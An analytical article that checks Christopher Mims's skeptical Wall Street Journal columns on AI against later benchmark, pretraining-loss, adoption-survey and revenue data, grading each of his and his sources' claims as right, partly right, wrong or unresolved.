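# Christopher Mims's skeptical AI columns in the Wall Street Journal, checked against later evidence

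## The columns, their dates and how to score them

Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, joined the paper in 2014 from the news site Quartz. He writes Keywords, which the Journal's author page describes as a weekly column on technology. He has a degree in neuroscience and behavioral biology from Emory University. AI is one of his many subjects, and the Cato Institute's biography also lists bidets, brain implants, batteries and flying taxis. It mentions a commentary award from SABEW, an association of business journalists. His books are *Arriving Today*, on supply chains, and *How to AI*, a guide organized around 24 "laws" of AI, which Kirkus Reviews dates to January 2026.

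Between 2023 and 2025, Mims argued in several columns that AI was improving and spreading more slowly, and reasoning less well, than its makers said. He put the case most plainly in *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* (31 May 2024). Other columns from the same years were mixed or enthusiastic.

Most of the columns concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that companies train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Once the best models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer measure further progress.

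### The columns of 2023 and early 2024

In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Mims wrote *AI Becomes Silicon Valley's Next Buzzy Bandwagon as Crypto Boom Fizzles*, about the people and money moving into AI from cryptocurrency and "Web3", the attempt to rebuild the web on blockchains. He reported that technologists broadly agreed generative AI could change how people live and work, despite its flaws. But some investors and executives saw "signs of froth". Ben Waber, chief executive of the workplace-analytics company Humanyze, said of the people promoting Web3 and those now promoting AI that ["the Venn diagram is a circle"](#).

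Mims suggested that the shift of talent and funding might be the refocusing the industry needed, even at the risk of another bubble. He did not conclude that AI would end up like crypto. Pixel Envy, a technology blog that excerpted the column at the time, said these tools differed from earlier fads because anyone could imagine a use for them, while few people could imagine one for meetings in virtual reality.

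About a year later, Mims was much more excited. For *I Tried Using AI to Replace Myself*, he spent two weeks using AI tools in every part of his work and home life. The column probably dates from the second half of March 2024. Mims mentions the GPT Store, which OpenAI opened that January, and a reader commenting on the MishTalk blog's extract discusses an Islamic State plot in Moscow that March as fresh news.

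Mims used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several smaller products for recipes, meeting notes, a friend's marketing plan and a logo for an imaginary clothing brand. He wrote that he had found nothing so "eye-opening and transformative" since getting his first smartphone. When he asked an assistant he had built for a column topic, it suggested one already on his list, which he found frightening. He wrote that he was convinced "we are now entering a new kind of industrial revolution", which many were calling the "Cognitive Revolution", and that it would affect 100 million knowledge workers in the US and 900 million elsewhere.

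Mims qualified the claim in the same column, calling the best tools "good advisers for tasks humans have done a million times before". He wrote that AI almost always automated tasks, not whole jobs, and that a person still had to coordinate the tools and do the abstract thinking. Even so, he expected job losses, writing that "while AI isn't going to eliminate jobs, people using AI will". The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu warned him that companies often use automation mainly to cut staff, which could widen inequality.

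On 16 May 2024 came *What I Got Wrong in a Decade of Predicting the Future of Tech*, a review of nearly 500 articles. Mims drew five lessons from his mistakes:

- Disruption is overrated, because big companies copy, buy or outlast most upstarts.
- Human factors govern the pace of change. He had assumed "again and again" that a technology only has to be invented to transform people's lives, when habits hold it back.
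- Tech is "full of people lying to themselves", usually without malice, since founders must believe their own pitch to sell it.
- Bubbles are useful even when they waste money, because a few important ideas survive them.
- People have more power over how technology develops than he once thought.

The second lesson matters most for what followed, because Mims confessed to expecting technology to spread too fast, and a writer correcting for that error will lean toward slower forecasts. The fourth lesson has the opposite effect. In explaining it, Mims listed AI and the mobile internet among the lasting products of the last tech bubble.

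### The argument of 31 May 2024

Two weeks later Mims applied several of these lessons to AI. *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* opens with Nvidia's soaring revenue and Elon Musk's prediction that human-level AI would arrive the following year, then warns of "significant disappointment" in both the technology and its returns. One reader commented that the piece would be "the centerpiece of his next lookback".

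The first premise is that improvement is slowing. Mims attributed most past gains to training on ever more text, and wrote that companies were running out of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, told him that progress had been only incremental for more than a year. Marcus also doubted that synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI models instead of people, would make up for the shortage.

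Next, Mims argued that models were becoming interchangeable. Once everyone knows how to build a technology, he reasoned, no company keeps an edge in performance, and the advantage goes to whoever can cut costs the most. He thought this had happened with electric cars and appeared to be happening with AI. Anshu Sharma, chief executive of the data-privacy startup Skyflow, concluded that startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic would suffer because, unlike Microsoft and Google, they could not afford years of heavy spending.

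The third premise is that a popular LLM service keeps costing money to run long after its training is paid for. The model has to compute each answer afresh, which takes far more resources than returning ordinary search results. Mims admitted that figures were "almost impossible to come by" and that estimates varied widely, but he still stated the conclusion firmly.

The last premise is that uses were narrow and adoption slow. Mims saw a large gap between workers who were "just playing with AI" and those who relied on it and paid for it. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, argued that AI could help some people do their jobs but could not replace them, so it was unlikely to save much on payroll. Mims added that AI made up facts, that workers would need training, and that habits change slowly.

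He concluded from all this that investment rested on the idea that AI would get "so much better, so fast, and be adopted so quickly" that its effects were hard to comprehend. "Mounting evidence suggests that won't be the case", he wrote. Just before that, he conceded that none of it meant that AI "won't, in the long run, transform all sorts of jobs and industries".

The concession makes the column compatible with much of what Mims had written in March, since a tool can be transformative at its present level and still be improving slowly. The two columns are less consistent on jobs. In March he expected that people using AI would eliminate jobs, but in May he reported Cappelli's view that the systems could not replace workers, without mentioning the earlier column.

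The premises also need separate scores, because some can hold while others fail. Models could improve enormously every year and still lose investors money if competition pushed prices down to cost. The conclusion is that AI won't both improve very fast and spread very fast, so slow adoption alone would make it true, even if the opening claim about improvement were wrong.

Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who writes a blog on innovation, defended the adoption half of Mims's argument on historical grounds. He cited *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2018 working paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that a major technology requires years of investment in new processes, products and skills before it raises productivity. That supports Mims on timing, but not the claim that the models themselves were improving more slowly, since the delay occurs however good the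 technology is.

### Scoring rules

Two existing methods of grading technology forecasts are hard to apply to Mims's columns. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attaches dates to his own predictions, such as "by" a certain year or "no earlier than" one, and later colors them green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. Mims's claims about AI have almost no dates, and the only dated forecast of AI's abilities in the 31 May column is Musk's. The programmer Dan Luu gives futurists an overall accuracy rate, such as 7% for Ray Kurzweil. Such a rate would mean little for Mims, because a dozen claims chosen for their relevance to AI are not a fair sample of a weekly column.

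A fair score holds Mims responsible for what he writes in his own voice, and Marcus, Cappelli, Sharma and Yann LeCun, the AI researcher he profiled that October, for what they told him. Quoting them doesn't by itself mean that Mims agrees, but sometimes he does. Right after Marcus's remarks on a plateau, Mims offers "further evidence of the slowdown" in his own voice, which makes the slowdown his claim too, although the stronger word, "plateau", is still Marcus's.

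Hedged claims earn less credit if they come true and less blame if they do not. Mims's claim that AI "could become a commodity" is hedged, while "The rate of improvement for AIs is slowing" is a flat statement. Claims without a deadline are judged as of December 2026, two and a half years after the main column, but claims about "the long run" stay open. A headline counts only if the same claim appears in the text, since editors often write the headlines.

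Each claim then gets two verdicts, one on whether it described the situation accurately when published and one on whether it held up as a forecast by December 2026. Data released later can settle the first verdict if they cover the time of publication. The possible verdicts are right, partly right, wrong, unresolved and too vague to score. "Significant disappointment may be on the horizon" is too vague to score because it gives no size or date for the disappointment.

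Take the claim that "the rate of improvement for AIs is slowing". As a description, it means that the best models gained less per year in the period before 31 May 2024 than they had earlier. Mims names no period, but Marcus speaks of the past 14 and a half months, which reaches back to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. If S(t) is the best score any model has reached by date t, on a scale with room left at the top, the average rate between two dates is:

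(S(t₂) − S(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

The description is right if this rate was lower after March 2023 than before. The forecast is right if the rate stayed low after May 2024.

Suppose the best score rose by 20 points in one year, 12 in the next and 25 in the third. A columnist who wrote at the end of the second year that progress was slowing would have described that year correctly but misled anyone who took the claim as a forecast. Marcus's "plateau" would have been wrong even as a description, because the score still rose that year. Mims's reason for the slowdown, a coming shortage of text, bears mainly on the forecast, because a future shortage cannot explain a slowdown that has already happened.

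The claims below come from a small selection of Mims's columns. The two latest are his profile of LeCun, *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (11 October 2024), and his 14 June 2025 column on the limits of models that work through problems step by step.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Measure that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (probable) | Mims | "we are now entering a new kind of industrial revolution" | Productivity and employment in knowledge work |
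| 31 May 2024 | Mims | "The rate of improvement for AIs is slowing" | Yearly gains of the best models, before and after that date |
| 31 May 2024 | Marcus, quoted by Mims | Core capabilities "have either reached a plateau, or at least have slowed down" | The same gains, with a plateau meaning almost none |
| 31 May 2024 | Marcus, paraphrased by Mims | Synthetic data "will be no better for large language models" than for self-driving cars | Results of models trained with and without synthetic data |
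| 31 May 2024 | Mims | "AI could become a commodity" | Gaps in score and price between leading models and their rivals |
| 31 May 2024 | Sharma, paraphrased by Mims | The future for startups like OpenAI and Anthropic "could be dim" | Their revenue, funding and survival |
| 31 May 2024 | Mims | AI remains "ruinously expensive to run" | Cost per answer, and running costs against revenue |
| 31 May 2024 | Cappelli, paraphrased by Mims | AI systems can help workers but "can't actually replace them" | Hiring, payrolls and the share of paid work AI completes alone |
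| 31 May 2024 | Mims | Habits are "among the biggest barriers to swift adoption" | Surveys of daily and paid use, compared with earlier technologies |
| 31 May 2024 | Mims | "Mounting evidence suggests that won't be the case", of very fast progress and adoption | Speed of improvement and of adoption, taken together |
| 11 October 2024 | LeCun, in the headline to the profile by Mims | AI is "dumber than a cat" | Tests of planning and of reasoning about the physical world |
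| 14 June 2025 | Mims | Outside coding and mathematics, models "aren't getting better at the rate they once did" | Yearly gains on benchmarks in other subjects |

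## Did AI improvement slow? Benchmarks and trend data

In May 2024, Mims argued that AI improvement was slowing, citing mainly the shortage of training text. He supported this with Marcus's remarks on synthetic data and incremental gains. He also noted that the best proprietary models were converging on the same test scores and that free models from Meta and Mistral were catching up.

He made a similar claim in April 2025, writing that performance "might be plateauing". In June he repeated it, but only for subjects other than coding and mathematics.

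### Diminishing returns without a slowdown

A shortage of text makes further gains more expensive, but they need not come more slowly. Suppose a model's error falls as computing power ("compute") grows, according to this rule:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

The exponent is illustrative. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. These are steep diminishing returns, because each further cut of 11% needs ten times as much compute as the one before. But the yearly cut also depends on how fast compute grows and whether methods improve:

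| Growth in compute over the year | Gain in efficiency from better methods | Cut in error that year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | none | 5% |
| 10 times | none | 11% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 16% |
| 100 times | none | 21% |

Even if everything Mims wrote about text was correct, it did not settle whether progress would slow. That depended on spending and new methods. Mims thought the spending was excessive, and he mentioned new methods only in passing, writing that profound breakthroughs become "exceedingly rare" as a technology matures.

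### The record up to May 2024

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to cover both the years before the column and the years after it. The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method resembles the grading of students who have sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics tests, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

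σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

Epoch sets the scale of the main index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds benchmarks. A ten-point gain near 130 may also differ in practical value from one near 160.

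By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, a gain of about 7 points. GPT-4o, the best model when Mims wrote, scored 128.3, a gain of 2.5 points over GPT-4 in 14 months, or about 2 a year. GPT-4 ranked first for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by a third of a point.

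By the test set out earlier, Mims accurately described improvement as slowing, and Marcus's phrase "incremental gains" was also accurate, but the evidence isn't strong. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-3.5 (104 to 122) overlaps its range for GPT-4, and Epoch advises caution with any score from before 2023. Marcus's period also begins with GPT-4's release, just after a large jump, which makes the following months look especially flat. When Epoch fits a straight line to the whole period before April 2024, it finds improvement of about 8 points a year and no slowdown within that period.

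### What happened after the column

The forecast soon proved wrong. Three weeks after the column, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took the lead on the index. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. By December, the full o1 had reached 142.7, 14 points above GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is about 16 points a year, roughly seven times the rate in the 14 months before the column.

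An Epoch analysis of scores since December 2021 found that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024, the month before the column. A later Epoch analysis fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024, against 6 for the others. The April date may partly reflect the jump that came with o1, since a fitted line with a single bend can steepen before the event that causes it. But models without reasoning training were also improving faster. Their best score rose by almost 9 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

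In September 2026 Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top score, 166. In November Epoch reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the range its September trend line implied for that week. Part of the eight-point rise comes from rescoring, because Epoch had by then raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 169.

METR, an independent evaluator, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives a figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This is how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

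METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update to the figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch also found a speed-up in METR's data, but a smaller one, of 40% from October 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

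The claim that "the rate of improvement for AIs is slowing" was therefore wrong as a forecast. The April 2025 remark about a plateau, which Mims hedged with "might", was wrong even about progress up to that point. The best score on Epoch's index had risen by more than 19 points in the year to mid-April 2025, when OpenAI released o3.

GPT-5, released that August, landed almost exactly on Epoch's trend line, 24 points above GPT-4, though many people saw it as belated proof of a plateau. Marcus titled his response *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. GPT-5 beat o3 by only 3 points, but o3 was less than four months old. Users who had seen several smaller releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had less reason to notice the total gain.

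### What the data argument left out

Mims treated pretraining on human text as the main source of progress. Reasoning models drew on another source, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests or a mathematics problem with a known solution. Reasoning models also use more computation when answering, because they write out long chains of steps first.

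*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the amount of text left on the internet.

Reinforcement learning also undercuts the claim about synthetic data, because the model learns from its own attempts. The checker discards most of the bad ones, whereas a model trained on unfiltered machine text may absorb the errors. Synthetic text has worked in pretraining too. Microsoft used it heavily to train Phi-4, a small model from December 2024 that scored 131 on Epoch's index, above the original GPT-4. Companies also paid specialists to write new problems and worked solutions, so the supply of human text was not fixed.

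Marcus's prediction that synthetic data would help LLMs no more than it had helped self-driving cars was therefore wrong. The column mentions "plenty of evidence" but cites none, so whether the evidence supported him in May 2024 is unresolved.

### Pretraining did stall for a while

The evidence better supports Mims on pretraining. In November 2024 The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February. It scored 137.6 on Epoch's index, the highest for a model without reasoning training but 5 points below o1, released two months earlier.

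Two years later OpenAI published its own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies track progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

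OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' digest of the announcement, lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the best recent models. This means the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

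Almost all of the later gain in pretraining came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining strength hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

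OpenAI's record would have supported Mims for a year and a half if he had written only that pretraining was about to yield much less. It gives less support to his explanation, that training text was running out. The internet did not grow tenfold in 2026, yet pretraining improved faster than before. The LessWrong forum user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, neither the stall nor the recovery is much evidence of how much text remains.

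The record has weaknesses. The test sample is small and contains only code, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can distort comparisons. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, which expresses doubt about this. The figures also come from one company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time, and notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

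In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have improved in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose about half as fast as the best open-weight score did. His 95% range for that ratio is 35% to 75%, and he is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, pretraining and later methods have each contributed a large share of the improvement.

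The claim that companies were running out of text to drive progress was partly right about where gains had come from. More text had been one major source, alongside larger models and more computing power. But the forecast that the shortage would hold models back was wrong.

### Outside coding and mathematics

The June 2025 claim is harder to test because Epoch's evidence of faster progress comes mostly from coding and mathematics. In its April 2026 report, progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures, all of which draw heavily on those subjects. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks that are harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though it tests programming. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not targeted.

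Newer tests are broader. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, including product design, architecture and video animation, and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains expert-level questions across many disciplines. The best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026, though the later model could use tools, which may explain part of the gain. Chollet and colleagues recorded a score of 3% for o3 in May 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

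The freelance projects are the best evidence here, because most involve neither mathematics nor software alone and clients had paid people to do them. They show that Mims's June claim was wrong as a forecast. Whether it accurately described progress at the time is unresolved, because these tests all date from 2025 and none shows how fast models had been improving in these fields before he wrote.

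Mims can fairly point to weaknesses that high scores conceal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Most of the errors were in visual perception. Epoch has also had models play a complex board game repeatedly, and as of July 2026 saw little evidence that they learned from experience. A customer might well notice these failures more than a 14-point rise on an index. But a model can be unreliable and have gaps in its abilities while still improving quickly.

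### Convergence

Mims was right when he wrote that the best proprietary models were converging. In May 2024, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were within about 2 points of each other on Epoch's index, less than the uncertainty in any one score. The leaders have stayed close. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's best model by 2 points in September 2026, and in November Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

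The gaps were wider for Google, xAI and Meta, whose best models in mid-August 2026 trailed Anthropic's by 5 to 7 points, or about five or six months of progress at the recent rate. The claim about proprietary models was partly right as a forecast.

Convergence was poor evidence for a slowdown, because rivals can reach similar scores either when the leader stalls or when they all improve at a similar speed. The first explanation fits 2023, when no model beat GPT-4's score while others caught up. But from late 2024, the leading companies' scores rose together by more than 30 points.

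Epoch's scores also show how far open-weight models lagged at different times:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1 month |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
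| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |

The lags are rough estimates because each score is uncertain by several points, but Mims was right that open models were catching up when he wrote. Within two months of his column, Meta had released a free model that matched GPT-4o. The gap later widened again, and in September 2026 Epoch found the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. As a forecast, Mims's claim was partly right, because open models closed most of the distance and then fell back to about half a year behind.

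## Was adoption slow and spending excessive? Surveys and company accounts

Mims based the second half of his May 2024 column on a few figures about AI use and money. He cited a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which three in four white-collar workers used AI at work. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks expenses, reported that only about a third of companies paid for an AI tool, up from 21% a year earlier. Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, had calculated that the industry spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips in 2023 and earned $3 billion in revenue. OpenAI had revenue of at least $2 billion and a valuation of nearly $90 billion, or about 45 times revenue.

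Mims took the difference between the first two figures as a sign of a "massive gulf" between people playing with AI and people relying on it. The figures can't show that, because one counts workers and the other counts firms. Suppose one firm has 910 employees and nine others have 10 each. If only the large firm pays for AI, 10% of firms are paying, but 91% of workers are at a firm that pays.

Three days later James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute replied in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?* (2024). He took Mims's points seriously but thought it was too early to say the revolution was losing steam. He cited a Goldman Sachs report, based on a Census Bureau survey, that put generative AI adoption even lower, at under 5% of firms.

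Goldman was still optimistic. Only 12% of the chief information officers it surveyed planned to spend at least 5% of their technology budgets on generative AI in the coming year, but half expected to within three years. The bank thought AI would add no more than 0.1 percentage points to US productivity growth until 2027, and that most of the worldwide gain would come after 2030. If that timetable was right, low adoption in 2024 was an ordinary early stage and weak evidence about AI's long-term prospects.

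### How fast use spread

Ramp's index measures the share of businesses on its platform that paid for an AI product each month. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, put it at 56.8% for October 2026. This can't be compared directly with the third that Mims cited, because Ramp has since changed its method. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gives 50.4% for March 2026 and calls this nearly double the level at the start of 2025. That implies about 26% in early 2025, lower than Mims's figure for the previous spring. On the newer series, the share more than doubled between early 2025 and October 2026.

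The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026) puts the rate at 25.0% by December 2026, 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months earlier.

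Because of an executive order, the Census questionnaire has called AI "Super Intelligence" since 19 October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Nobody yet knows whether the new wording changes the answers, which is another reason for caution about the latest readings.

Gallup's surveys come closest to a continuous series. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 21% of US workers used AI in their jobs at least occasionally in 2023. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% used it at least a few times a year by August 2026.

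Growth in AI adoption paused in 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no increase that November, and the investment firm Apollo had published a chart of Census data showing that use at large firms slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Growth resumed within months of both pauses, which had seemed to support Mims.

AI has spread quickly by historical standards. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that about 39% of working-age Americans had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. They put the comparable figure for the internet at about 20% two years after it became commercially available. If "slow adoption" means that few people or firms would take up AI, the claim was wrong.

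### Why the surveys disagree

The latest estimates run from 16% to almost 90%, depending on the question:

| Source | Who is covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |
| Ramp | US businesses that buy through Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | 56.8%, October 2026 |
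| Gallup | US employees | Use at work a few times a year or more | 53%, August 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | Daily use at work | 16%, August 2026 |
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of US firms | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 25.0%, late 2026 |

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) warns against averaging such figures. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and an organization counts as using AI if a single department does. Most US firms are tiny, so the Census figure mainly describes small businesses. By October 2026, Willison's averages of the Census data showed 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

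Estimates of AI adoption also depend heavily on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but the figure was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. A payment doesn't show that anyone used the product.

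### How much work changed

Mims was right about depth of use. Gallup found that 16% of employees use AI daily, up from 12% in late 2025, but daily users are still less than a third of all employees who use it. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organizations have adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

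Managers report much the same. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before.

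Firms' answers to the Census survey help explain why. Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms using AI had not changed their business to accommodate it. Among those using generative AI, 85% named writing or editing documents and email as a main use, and 13% named coding. In the Census working paper, 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

Spending is even more uneven. In October 2026 the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, about the price of a cheap subscription. The median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee that month.

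Mims wrote that new models take "a long time" to affect how most people work, which was accurate then and has held up so far. He was partly right that habits would be among the biggest barriers. Gallup found that manager support strongly predicts frequent use, which fits his view that people need help to change. But firms in the Census survey that Pethokoukis cited also blamed privacy and security concerns and immature technology.

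### Revenue, prices and the startups

OpenAI's revenue grew much faster than Mims allowed for in the column. He reported that the company hoped to double its $2 billion in revenue by 2025. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had reached more than $20 billion in 2025. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, about 25 times that revenue. Mims thought revenue came nowhere near justifying the 2024 valuation, which was about 4.5 times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

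Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. That October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Sharma's forecast that the future for such startups "could be dim" was therefore wrong, though he had hedged it.

Sharma was right that competing would take enormous sums. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that spending on computing rose sharply along with revenue at the leading AI companies. But he misjudged how much money investors would give them. Neither company's revenue figure shows whether it made a profit, so the column's doubts about returns remain unresolved.

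The sources of that revenue also give Mims some support. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supplied 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned from Ramp's customers, and that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department. Growth has also slowed. In October, spending on tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

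Payments data from a broader group of companies look stronger. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracked nearly 20,000 AI businesses and found that their combined revenue rose 103% in the year to November 2026. The median business grew 41%. Annualized growth over the latest 13 weeks was about 80%, down from 140% a few months before.

Mims also called AI "ruinously expensive to run". Whether that is true depends on what one measures, because

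total bill = price per token × number of tokens

and the two have moved in opposite directions. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In October 2026, Kharazian reports, the average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell 21% in a single month. If total token spending rose about 1% that month, businesses used roughly 28% more tokens (1.01 ÷ 0.79).

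The average price can fall because customers switch to cheaper models, so it doesn't measure only the cost of a given ability. The GPT-3.5 comparison holds ability constant, and it shows that Mims was wrong if he meant that a given answer would stay expensive, but he was right that a popular service would keep running up large bills.

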